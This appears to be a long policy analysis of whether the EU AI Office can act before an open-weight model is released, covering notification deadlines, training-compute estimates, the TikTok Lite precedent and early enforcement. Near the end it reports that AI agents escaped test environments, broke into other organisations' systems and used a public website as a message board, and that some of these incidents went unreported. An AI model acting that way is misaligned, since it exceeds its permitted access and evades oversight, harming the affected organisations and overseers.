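The same article reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. The Commission's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, so it needed Anthropic's consent. In a similar case today, the Commission could adopt a decision requesting access and fine a company that refused, but it would have to justify that decision for the particular model.

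## Whether there is enough time between notification and release

The AI Office has to complete several steps before it can ask a company to hold back a model. How many it can finish before the upload depends on when the company notifies the Commission and how soon it publishes the model. Two hypothetical timelines for the Lyon company, using training times from real models, show the difference. Both assume the Commission is right that the Act applies before release.

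### How long developers have taken

The closest real match for the Lyon company's model is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of chip time on up to 16,384 chips, or about 78 days if all of them ran throughout. Meta said on 18 April 2024 that the model was still training, and it published the weights on 23 July, so fewer than 96 days passed between the end of training and release. OpenAI took longer with GPT-4, preparing it for launch from early August 2022 until its release in March 2023.

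Further training of an existing model can be much quicker. DeepSeek made R1 from the base version of its V3 model. It reported that the two main training runs took about 198 and 80 hours on 512 chips, which is less than 12 days in total. R1 was published 25 days after V3, although DeepSeek had started work on it earlier. Outside estimates put both models well below 10^25 operations, but the same technique could push a larger model over the threshold.

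### Which periods the law fixes

The Commission sets most of the deadlines itself. Article 91 of the AI Act requires a request for information to state a period for the reply, but sets no minimum or maximum. Article 92 does the same for requests for access to a model. A company can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline expires. Article 13 of the procedural regulation then requires the Commission to consider whether an extension would harm the investigation, and an approaching release date would be an obvious reason to refuse.

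The main fixed period comes from product law, through Article 94 of the Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*). Under Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), an authority must give a company at least 10 working days to be heard before it takes a "measure, decision or order". It may act first if a hearing is impossible because of urgency based on health, safety or another public interest that the relevant law protects. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review what it did.

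A request to withhold a model probably triggers the 10 days, since Article 93 calls such steps "measures". It is less clear whether a decision demanding access does. Article 18 is worded broadly enough to cover one, but Recital 164 describes the Article 18 rights as a safeguard "where needed" beyond those in the Act, and Article 92 already sets out what a request for access must contain. In competition law the Commission can demand documents without a prior hearing, and a court would probably treat access to a model similarly. A cautious Commission might allow the 10 days anyway.

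Article 18 also seems to cover interim measures, for which the procedural regulation sets no hearing period. Such an order requires urgency, but urgency doesn't automatically remove the hearing. If the release is a month away, the Commission has time to hear the company first.

Companies have longer to answer preliminary findings, which set out the Commission's case before a fine. The draft regulation allowed at least 14 days, as Digital Watch reported, and the final version allows at least 21. This period applies only to fines, so a company could not use it to delay a request or order to withhold the weights.

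Before an evaluation, the AI Office must also consult the AI Board. In its rules of procedure, the European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) allowed at least five working days for a written vote, in which silence counted as agreement. For a meeting, members had to receive the papers seven days ahead, or three in urgent cases if the chair agreed. Article 92 requires only that the AI Office consult the Board, so a vote may be unnecessary. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Board endorsed new rules on 18 November 2026. He mentions no change to the deadlines, so the older ones are a reasonable guide.

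| Step | Legal period | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Without delay, and two weeks at most | Article 52 |
| Dialogue with the provider | Optional, no fixed length | Articles 91 to 93 |
| Reply to an information request | No fixed length, the Commission sets it | Article 91 |
| Consultation of the AI Board | Five working days for a written vote, or papers three to seven days before a meeting | Board's 2024 rules |
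| Access to the model | No fixed length, the Commission sets it | Article 92 and the procedural regulation, Article 2 |
| Testing | No fixed length | None |
| Hearing before a measure or order | At least 10 working days, or afterwards if urgent | Article 94, with Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation |
| Request for measures | No fixed length | Article 93 |
| Interim order | No fixed length | Procedural regulation, Article 5(3) |
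| Reply to preliminary findings | At least 21 days, for fines only | Procedural regulation, Article 7 |

All periods under the Act and the procedural regulation start on the working day after the event that triggers them. Weekends and public holidays can therefore delay the start by several days, particularly in May, when the Commission closes for Ascension and Whit Monday.

### Notice before a long training run

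In the favourable case, the Lyon company decides on its training run on 21 December 2026 and notifies the Commission two weeks later. Training takes 78 days, an estimate based on Meta's figures, and the company then spends about six weeks on its own tests. The dates for the AI Office are assumptions, except where the 10 working days determine them.

| Date in 2027 | Company | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
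| 4 January | Notifies the Commission | |
| 11 January | Starts training | |
| 18 January | | Requests information by 15 February |
| 15 February | Asks for two more weeks | Agrees |
| 1 March | Replies | |
| Early March | | Consults the Board at its scheduled meeting |
| 8 March | | Invites comments on a planned access decision |
| 23 March | | Adopts the decision |
| 30 March | Finishes training | |
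| 6 April | Gives access | Starts testing |
| 4 May | | Finishes testing and invites comments on a planned request to withhold the weights |
| 10 May | Finishes its own tests | |
| 24 May | | Sends the request |
| 1 June | Planned release | |

The AI Office finishes eight days early, even after granting an extension and holding two hearings, one of which the law may not require. The hearings and a week's notice to the Board take about five of the 21 weeks between notification and release. The remaining time is spent on steps whose length depends on the AI Office and the company.

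In this calendar, the AI Office has enough time largely because it prepares while the company is still training the model. By early March the model has passed 10^25 operations, so on the Commission's reading it is a systemic-risk model that the AI Office may evaluate. Article 92 does not require the AI Office to wait for a finished model before consulting the Board. If it waited until April, it could not count on an ordinary meeting, because the Board's four meetings listed by the European Commission for 2026 were between 62 and 98 days apart. It would have to call an extra meeting or use the written procedure.

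Sending the first request within two weeks seems realistic. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, 22 days after the AI Office gained the power to send them. But the AI Office may prefer to start with dialogue. The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its powers where dialogue is not enough. A dialogue that lasted until April would use up most of the advantage of early notice.

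Testing is the step most likely to overrun. The calendar allows four weeks for it, but only if the testers are ready on 6 April. The European Commission can appoint members of its scientific panel as testers directly, or choose from a standing list of experts if it has drawn one up. Otherwise it may first have to publish a call for applicants. If the tests took six weeks, they would end on 18 May, and the 10 working days for the next hearing would end on 1 June, the day of the release, so the AI Office would need to invoke urgency.

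A delay over access like the one with Anthropic's Mythos would be worse. If the provider resisted for two months after the decision on 23 March, the testers would have about nine days left.

### An existing model that crosses the threshold late

Suppose the company instead sells hosted access to an older model, trained with 9 × 10^24 operations. It never notified the Commission because the model was below the threshold. On 3 May 2027 it decides to train the model with 2 × 10^24 more operations and publish the new weights on 1 June. On a cluster a quarter the size of Meta's, the extra training takes about 16 days, and the model passes 10^25 operations roughly halfway through.

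The company knows on 3 May that the model will cross the threshold. The two-week notification period, allowing for Whit Monday, ends on 18 May. Article 52 also requires notification "without delay", so the Commission could object if a company waited until the last day for no good reason, but proving that the delay was unjustified would not recover the lost time.

| Date in 2027 | Company | AI Office |
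|---|---|---|
| 3 May | Starts further training | |
| 11 May | Model passes 10^25 operations | |
| 18 May | Notifies the Commission | |
| 19 May | Finishes training | Requests information and starts a written vote of the Board |
| 26 May | | Receives the Board's vote and adopts an access decision without a hearing |
| 28 May | Gives access | Starts testing |
| 31 May | | Issues an urgent request or interim order, if it has grounds |
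| 1 June | Planned release | |

The ordinary procedure takes too long for this schedule. Even if the AI Office announced on 18 May that it wanted the weights withheld, without first asking any questions, the 10 working days for the hearing would end on 1 June. If there were no hearing, the vote were quick and the company cooperated fully, testers would have four days, including a weekend. That might be enough to check whether someone can remove the safeguards, but hardly enough to judge whether the model would give real help to someone making a pathogen.

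The company could also notify later without breaking the two-week limit. Estimates of training computation are uncertain. If the company had honestly expected to stay just below the threshold, the two weeks would run from 11 May, when the model crossed it, and the notice could arrive a week before release. With training runs as short as those for R1, a company could decide to train a model, finish training it and publish the weights before the two weeks were over. It would still have to show that it had notified "without delay", but it would not have missed the two-week deadline.

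The company's hosted service improves the AI Office's legal position, because a company that is already a provider would find it harder to argue that the Act does not yet apply. The AI Office could also have questioned the company about the older model at any time, but would have had no particular reason to do so in April.

### Test results a few days before release

The AI Office learns from early notice that a large model is coming, but not what the model can do. Suppose that in the favourable calendar both the company's tests and the AI Office's run late, and the first worrying results arrive on Thursday 27 May. The AI Office already has its documents, has consulted the Board and has access to the model. But a 10-working-day hearing would last until 10 June, so the AI Office could act before the release only by using the exception for urgency.

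The company might object that the Commission had known about the model since January and created the urgency by waiting. That objection would be fair if testers had withheld the results since April, but much less fair if nobody could have had them earlier. The Commission would also have to act on results that nobody had yet replicated, though it could lift a mistaken order after hearing the company.

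The AI Office could reduce this problem by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save during training. Meta published test scores for a 15 April 2024 checkpoint of its largest Llama 3 model, which it released more than three months later. The Commission's right to employee-level access should cover checkpoints too.

An early checkpoint can lack abilities that appear later, especially when the last stage of training teaches the model to use tools or to reason at length. A bad result in February would still give the AI Office a reason to look more closely in April. A reassuring result would be weaker evidence, so the testers would need to repeat the most important tests on the finished weights. Having already written the tests and set up the equipment, they might need days instead of weeks.

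A company can also postpone the release. If its own test results arrive on 27 May, it may need more time to study them, whatever the AI Office does. Publishing five days after an alarming result would make it harder for the company to argue that it had assessed the risk properly. But the law sets no minimum interval between the last test and the upload.

### How quickly TikTok withdrew a feature

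The Commission acted quickly in April 2024 over TikTok Lite, a version of the video app that had just launched in France and Spain. Adult users could earn points by watching videos or inviting friends, and exchange them for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission feared this would encourage addictive use, particularly by children, because it suspected TikTok had no effective age checks. Under the DSA, a very large platform must submit a risk assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks.

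CDE Almería's *European Commission initiates second formal procedure against TikTok* (2024), a Spanish documentation centre's copy of the Commission's announcement, gives the dates. On 17 April the Commission asked TikTok for the risk assessment by the following day, and TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings, demanded the assessment by 23 April and said it intended to suspend the rewards programme. It gave TikTok until 24 April to defend itself. The suspension would have lasted 60 days and been renewable, according to Agence Europe's *TikTok lambasted for second time by EU*.

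Kroet (2024), in *TikTok suspends rewards in Lite app in the wake of EU probe*, reported that TikTok delivered the assessment on 23 April and voluntarily suspended the rewards the next day. New users lost them immediately and existing users in France and Spain by the end of the week, while TikTok paused the launch in other member states. TikTok suspended the rewards seven days after the Commission first requested the assessment and two days after its threat, and the Commission never had to issue the order. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2024) reported in *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* that TikTok's promise to withdraw the programme permanently became binding 105 days after the proceedings opened.

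TikTok could end the programme after launch because it ran the service, and nobody could keep a working copy. Had TikTok published a model's weights instead, people could have copied them during those seven days. A similar response would help with open weights only if the Commission started at least a week before the upload.

The Commission also had an easier breach to prove. The DSA expressly required a risk assessment before launch, and TikTok had not produced one, so the Commission did not need to test anything. The AI Office could try the same approach by asking for a company's risk assessment and treating its absence as the apparent breach. This would avoid the Board consultation and the dispute over access. In the late calendar, it could request the assessment on 19 May, announce on 24 May that it intended to issue an order, and issue it on 27 May, five days before the release.

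The approach has three weaknesses under the AI Act. The Commission gave TikTok two days to respond, but the Lyon company could insist on 10 working days unless the Commission justified the urgency. The company could also dispute that Article 55 required the assessment before release, an argument TikTok could hardly make under the DSA. And if the company sent a complete assessment on 20 May that found the risks acceptable, the AI Office could not rely on a missing document. It would need its own evidence to challenge that finding, and would again have to rely on four days of testing.

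## Which open-weight models the AI Office would hear about

In both calendars, the Lyon company told the Commission that a large model was coming. Many developers of open-weight models never have to notify it, because they train with less computation than the Act's threshold. Others work outside the EU and may not send the notice even when the Act requires it. Without a notice, the AI Office might learn of a model from its launch as a hosted service, from a tip-off, or only when the weights are uploaded.

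### Estimating training computation

The European Commission's guidelines describe two ways to estimate how many operations a training run takes. One multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. The other starts from the model and its training data, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the estimate is:

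operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mostly weights. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Many leading open models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a small part of the network. The usual estimate of their training compute counts only the active parameters, the ones a given token uses. The guidelines give the short formula for dense models only, but their general method counts the operations performed in each pass, which gives the same result.

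DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took an estimated 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the 10^25 operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on only slightly more text, but that model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for each token, so its training took more than 11 times as much computation.

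*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot trained K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.0 × 10^24 operations. Moonshot later trained a successor from K2 on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. The Commission counts such further training towards the same model, which brings the total to about 5.9 × 10^24, still below the threshold.

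It is less clear whether Kimi K3 passed the threshold of 10^25 operations, because its training token count has not been confirmed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced the model as a hosted service and promised the weights by 27 July 2026. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that the weights appeared that day, and that 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are active. With that many active parameters, K3 would pass the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens. If Moonshot had used 15.5 trillion, as it did for K2, the main run would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold.

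The total also includes later training meant to improve the model and the computation used to generate any synthetic training data that the developer keeps private. K3 therefore probably passed the threshold, but an outsider can't be sure.

| Model | Weights published | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 trillion |
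| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 45 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 52 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | No confirmed figure | Probably above 10^25 | 16 trillion |
| K2-Horizon (largest version) | November 2026 | 23 billion | No confirmed figure | Probably below 10^25 | 72 trillion |

The last row comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of six open models that, despite the name, are not Moonshot's. The largest ranks first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks against four other open-weight models from around the same time. Training it on 36 trillion tokens, the largest training set among the examples in the Commission's guidelines, would bring it only halfway to the threshold.

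K2-Horizon's developers used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in pre-training. Generating them with a model with 100 billion active parameters would have taken about 2 × 10^24 operations. The guidelines exclude this computation when the synthetic data is publicly accessible, and its developers published their training data. A developer that kept the same data private would have to count the computation.

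The Act does not define the threshold by number of parameters, though some commentary uses that number as a shortcut. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), on the choices facing Chinese developers in the EU, equates the threshold with about 70 billion parameters. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters in total but falls below the threshold, while a dense model with 70 billion would pass it only after training on about 24 trillion tokens.

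### Capable models below the threshold

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^25 operations to train in mid-2024 would have taken about 3 × 10^23 two years later. That is only about three times the figure at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

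Moonshot's own figure is lower. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the company puts K3's overall scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of K2, which it released a year earlier. This compares two models from one developer, so it doesn't contradict the broader estimate, but it is a reason not to treat sixfold as a constant.

The Act partly allows for progress in AI because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission expects that level to rise over time, so a model that only equals the best of 2024 no longer qualifies. A rising threshold makes sense for ranking models, but it makes less sense for a danger such as help with building a pathogen, which does not shrink when better models appear.

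Frontier models may also be closer to the threshold than many people assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high. He did not say whether any took less than 10^25. But if a leading closed model took 2 × 10^25 operations, a sixfold annual gain in training efficiency would let an open developer match it six months later with about 8 × 10^24, which is too few to trigger the Act's presumption of high-impact capabilities.

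Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, widens this gap. The guidelines exclude the computation used to train the stronger model, although they count the computation used to generate its outputs if the data stays private. All About Industries quotes Michael Kratsios, a White House science official, as alleging that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Even if he is right, the computation used to train Fable would not count toward K3's total.

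A developer below the computation threshold may not have to notify, however capable its model is. Article 52(1) ties the duty to notify to high-impact capabilities, so its wording could cover a model that matched the best with a smaller training run. But until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, the guidelines recognise only two triggers, the computation threshold and certain modifications of models that already have high-impact capabilities. The Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act (secondary legislation that the Parliament and Council can block). Benchmarks would cover efficient models, but a developer often learns its model's scores only after training, so it would notify later than under a rule based on planned computation.

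Once open weights are published, anyone can inspect the file and count the active parameters, but they must still rely on the provider for the number of training tokens and the details of later training. Cerqueira Da Costa's complaint that regulators cannot verify the figures providers declare is therefore only partly right for open weights. Before publication, outsiders cannot check any of these figures. The Commission can now demand them, but only if it has a reason to ask.

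### Designation and alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk under the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, however much computation its training took. The preamble, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, lists examples including the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. K3 would be a strong candidate even if its training compute turned out to be 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that K3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of agentic knowledge work when it was released.

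Some of the criteria depend on how many users a model has, so they are useless before release. They also fit open weights poorly afterwards. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but people who download a file and run it themselves need not register with anyone. The model's size, data, modalities and test results are better evidence for an early decision, though the developer has nearly all of it.

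The Act sets no earliest date for the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk. On the narrow reading, the Commission could not designate a model still in development. On its own reading it could, but it might struggle to collect the evidence. Since risk investigations cover only systemic-risk models, the AI Office would need to justify testing a smaller model as a check on the provider's basic duties.

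The scientific panel's experts can warn the AI Office of concrete risks and alert it that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. Article 91(3), as reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, also lets the panel ask the Commission to request information from a provider if the panel needs it for its own tasks. Those tasks include advising on which models pose systemic risk, so a request does not require a suspected breach.

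But the panel's members have to know that the model exists. Researchers might notice an unusually strong hosted version or a preview, or an employee might report it. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool. Without such a source, neither the panel nor the AI Office is likely to hear about an efficient model that its developer trains in private and uploads without warning.

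The interval before weights are published can be short even when the release is widely expected. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after the model's hosted launch, which SemiAnalysis dates to 16 July 2026. The Commission could in principle have designated K3 in those 11 days, because it had been able to designate models since August 2025. It could not yet have demanded answers or access, because those powers began on 2 August, six days after the upload.

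If the same thing happened today, the Commission would have those powers but not enough time to use them before the upload. Assuming that designation requires a hearing of 10 working days, a hearing that began on the day K3 launched would have ended on 30 July at the earliest, three days after the upload. A provider must meet the systemic-risk duties once the Commission informs it of its designation, so those duties would have come too late to affect what Moonshot published.

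### Developers outside the EU

A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative before marketing a model, and that representative could be another source of information. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up its documentation and met its other duties, keeps copies of the documentation, and answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. The AI Office could therefore receive a warning, perhaps before release.

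The open-source exemption means that providers of models without systemic risk do not have to appoint a representative in the EU. If a company in Hangzhou publishes a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations under a free licence, the AI Office may have nobody in the EU to contact.

The exemption depends on the licence, and many open-weight licences fail the Commission's test. A developer loses the exemption by limiting the model to research, or by requiring large companies to buy a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Yicai Global describes K3's licence as a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, while SemiAnalysis found that the model's page lists its own licence. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on Hugging Face, calls the terms for the weights more restrictive than those for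 the accompanying code. If K3 is above the threshold, Moonshot needs a representative whatever the licence allows.

A worldwide upload may not count as placing a model on the EU market, although the Commission's guidelines suggest that it does. The guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market include the first upload to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market", and they treat the developer, not the repository, as the provider. A Chinese developer could argue that it never aimed the file at Europeans. Under Article 6 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, an online offer counts as available in the EU only if it targets users there, and their being able to open the page is not enough. DeepSeek made a similar argument to the Garante about its app.

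The Commission would probably win a dispute over whether a model was placed on the EU market if the developer supports European languages, advertises to European businesses or sells them hosted access. The outcome is less certain if the developer only uploads the weights under a worldwide licence. Under a fallback in the guidelines, a model supplied outside the EU counts as placed on the EU market once another company builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service there. That can happen months after publication, so if only the fallback applied, the developer would have no obligations under the Act before releasing the weights.

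Developers can also exclude the EU in their licences. According to the European Commission, a developer that rules out distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way" is not the provider. If another company later brings the model into the EU, that company becomes the provider instead. It would have to document and test a model it did not train, possibly without access to the training data. Few businesses could do this well for a systemic-risk model, so sensible ones would not bring one into the EU.

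Cerqueira Da Costa points out that Meta declined to release its multimodal Llama 4 models in the EU, but Europeans can still get them easily through Ollama, a tool for downloading and running open models. Tencent has excluded the EU in licences for its Hunyuan models. This might discourage a bank from using them, but it does not stop copies from reaching Europe. A developer could use such a clause to avoid the Act, and would then have no reason to tell the AI Office about a dangerous model before releasing it.

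### Who has come forward

Under the Code of Practice, the AI Office should get earlier and fuller information, but only from companies that sign it. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Mistral, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which have published open weights. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list. Providers that don't sign can, for instance, give the Commission a comparison of their own measures with the Code's.

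Developers below the threshold can also sign, since Article 56(7) lets them take on the commitments for systemic-risk models voluntarily. This would be a simple way for the developer of an efficient but powerful model to keep the AI Office informed, but it would also mean a good deal of work that competitors avoid.

Huxiu reports that no Chinese developer of large models signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content, which had about 190 signatories in August 2026. Huxiu suggests that Chinese companies are caught between European requirements and possible Chinese limits on exporting advanced weights. The labelling code has no bearing on notification, so their decision not to sign is only a weak sign of how they will treat the rules for models.

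Better evidence comes from the summaries of training content, which every provider must publish, open-source or not. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. It found none from Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba, though it listed all three among the companies that had recently released models. The group said summaries were very hard to find, so it may have missed some. Still, a company that has not published a document anyone can look for seems less likely to have sent a confidential one on time.

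Outsiders cannot easily check which models the Commission has been notified about. *Article 52*(6), as reproduced by the European Commission, requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No such list appears to be public as of early December 2026, and there is no known public record of a notification by Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta or Mistral. These companies may still have notified the Commission, since the Act does not require providers to announce it. The Commission's information requests of August 2026 don't show who has notified either. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to companies in Asia, Europe and the United States, but *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) notes that the Commission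 did not name the companies.

The missing list also affects people who modify open weights. Under the guidelines, someone who trains another company's model further becomes a provider if the extra training takes more than a third of the original computation. If they don't know the original figure and can't estimate it, they use a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other. A company that wants to adapt K3 and can't estimate its training computation would therefore become a provider above either 3.3 × 10^24 or 3.3 × 10^22 operations, depending on a classification that the Commission has not published.

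## What the first months of enforcement show

Outsiders have to judge the Commission's work from official statements, press reports and what companies choose to disclose. By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, no developer was publicly known to have delayed, changed or cancelled a release at the AI Office's request, whether the model was open-weight or hosted. The other steps the AI Office took in those months give some idea of how quickly it works and whether it pays attention to unreleased models.

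### Waiting for access to Mythos

In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos, which it had warned could help hackers. By early May, the Commission had met the company several times but still had no access to the model, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules*. A Commission spokesperson said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, model access".

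Anthropic agreed to give access in June, but the arrangement may not have worked smoothly. In late July The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled in recent months to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos. The Commission had promised a blueprint for structured access. Cornelißen writes that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and nobody has reported that the Commission used its new power to demand access to either model.

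The episode is poor evidence of what the Commission can achieve now, because the Commission then depended on Anthropic's consent, but it is more useful as evidence of the risk of delay. Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers, so after months of meetings the Commission could still examine the model and ask for changes that would reach every user. A developer planning to publish its weights could have done so during those months.

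### Thirty-six people

The Next Web reported that the unit evaluating the most advanced models has 36 people. They cover four risks: help with biological attacks, loss of control over a model, offensive hacking and large-scale manipulation. An even split would leave nine people to handle each risk for all providers worldwide. Five members of the European Parliament from several political groups had warned the Commission on 18 May that the AI Office's resources did not seem to match its tasks.

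In July, think tanks, members of parliament and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter urging the AI Office to use its powers actively, as soon as concerns arise. This is sensible advice for open weights, because proof of harm usually comes only after publication. But acting on early concerns requires enough staff to look into more models, including many that turn out to be harmless.

Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That figure is not directly comparable with the 36, who belong to a single unit, but the difference in scope does not easily explain so wide a gap. Christoph adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, which limits how much work the AI Office can outsource. The news site Forkast reports that the AI Office was recruiting about 40 more contract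 staff, including technology specialists and legal officers, with applications due by 8 September. People who applied that late are unlikely to have done much work on models released in 2026.

The shortage probably affects testing more than paperwork. A few officials can write a request for information and send it to 30 companies. Testing whether one model would help a novice make a pathogen can take several specialists weeks, and few of the 36 are likely to have the right background. If three developers planned to publish weights in the same month as the Lyon company, the AI Office would probably have to choose which model to test.

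### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview on 26 August (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Forkast dates the requests to 29 August, which must be wrong if Virkkunen discussed them on the 26th.

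One set of questions concerned safety and security. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after making it available. The other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered informal questions.

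She did not name any recipients. Some developers of the "most advanced" models received requests, but others did not, because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. Cornelißen cites a Commission spokesman who similarly said that the requests went mainly to companies outside this informal exchange. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba may well have received the copyright questions, since researchers in Dublin had found no training summary from any of them, but neither the companies nor the Commission has confirmed this. The Commission has not published the deadlines for replying.

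The question about theft matters most for unpublished weights, and the question about monitoring makes sense mainly for hosted models. None of the published accounts mentions a question about future release dates or whether a company plans to publish weights, and the AI Office would need to know both to intervene in time.

The word "simple" may also matter, because in EU competition law a company may leave a simple request unanswered and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer. A formal decision obliges it to reply. Euractiv describes a similar process under the AI Act, in which a company can be fined for not answering only after the Commission sends a second request. A company two weeks from a release could ignore the first request and publish before it had to answer the second. The Act does not seem to require two requests, so the Commission could presumably start with a binding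 one when time is short.

In May, Christoph had written that early requests to all signatories of the Code of Practice would establish a routine baseline and expose gaps before they became accepted practice. Waiting for a specific failure would make the regulator look reactive. The AI Office sent routine questions three weeks after it gained the power to do so, though not to every signatory. This is mildly encouraging for early intervention because it suggests that the AI Office will write to a company without waiting for a scandal.

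### How the AI Office learned of incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed during the summer that models had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) says that Google reported a similar incident in September. The Commission has published a template for the serious-incident reports that Article 55 requires. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

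OpenAI did not file a report in every case. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that it had not reported one security incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 18 September).

| Incident | How it became public | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it in July | Yes |
| OpenAI agents use a German-language website as a message board | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Euractiv says no, while Cornelißen, citing Reuters, says yes |
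| OpenAI agents target an online software registry in May | Outside researchers published their findings on 11 September | No |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | Anthropic disclosed it after reviewing its own tests | Not publicly confirmed |

Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained about the first incident that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Bastians and Herbosch note that OpenAI had also disclosed the break-in to the AI Office. In the software registry case, about four months passed before outsiders revealed what had happened. A developer could train a model further, test it and publish the weights in less time.

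OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv infers that the company may read the duty to report "serious incidents" fairly narrowly, and says the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

Even a generous reading of the duty to report serious incidents would leave a gap for open weights. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the Lyon company's testers find in April that the model can help design a pathogen, there is no incident to report because nobody has been harmed. The AI Office would therefore not learn from incident reports about a dangerous ability found only in testing, though such an ability may be the main danger of an open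 release.

The European Commission says the AI Office has opened a channel for companies to complain about the provider of a model they build on, in addition to its whistleblower tool. Warnings about unreleased weights are more likely to come from employees, because most companies start building on a model only after they have access to it.

### Questions about unreleased models

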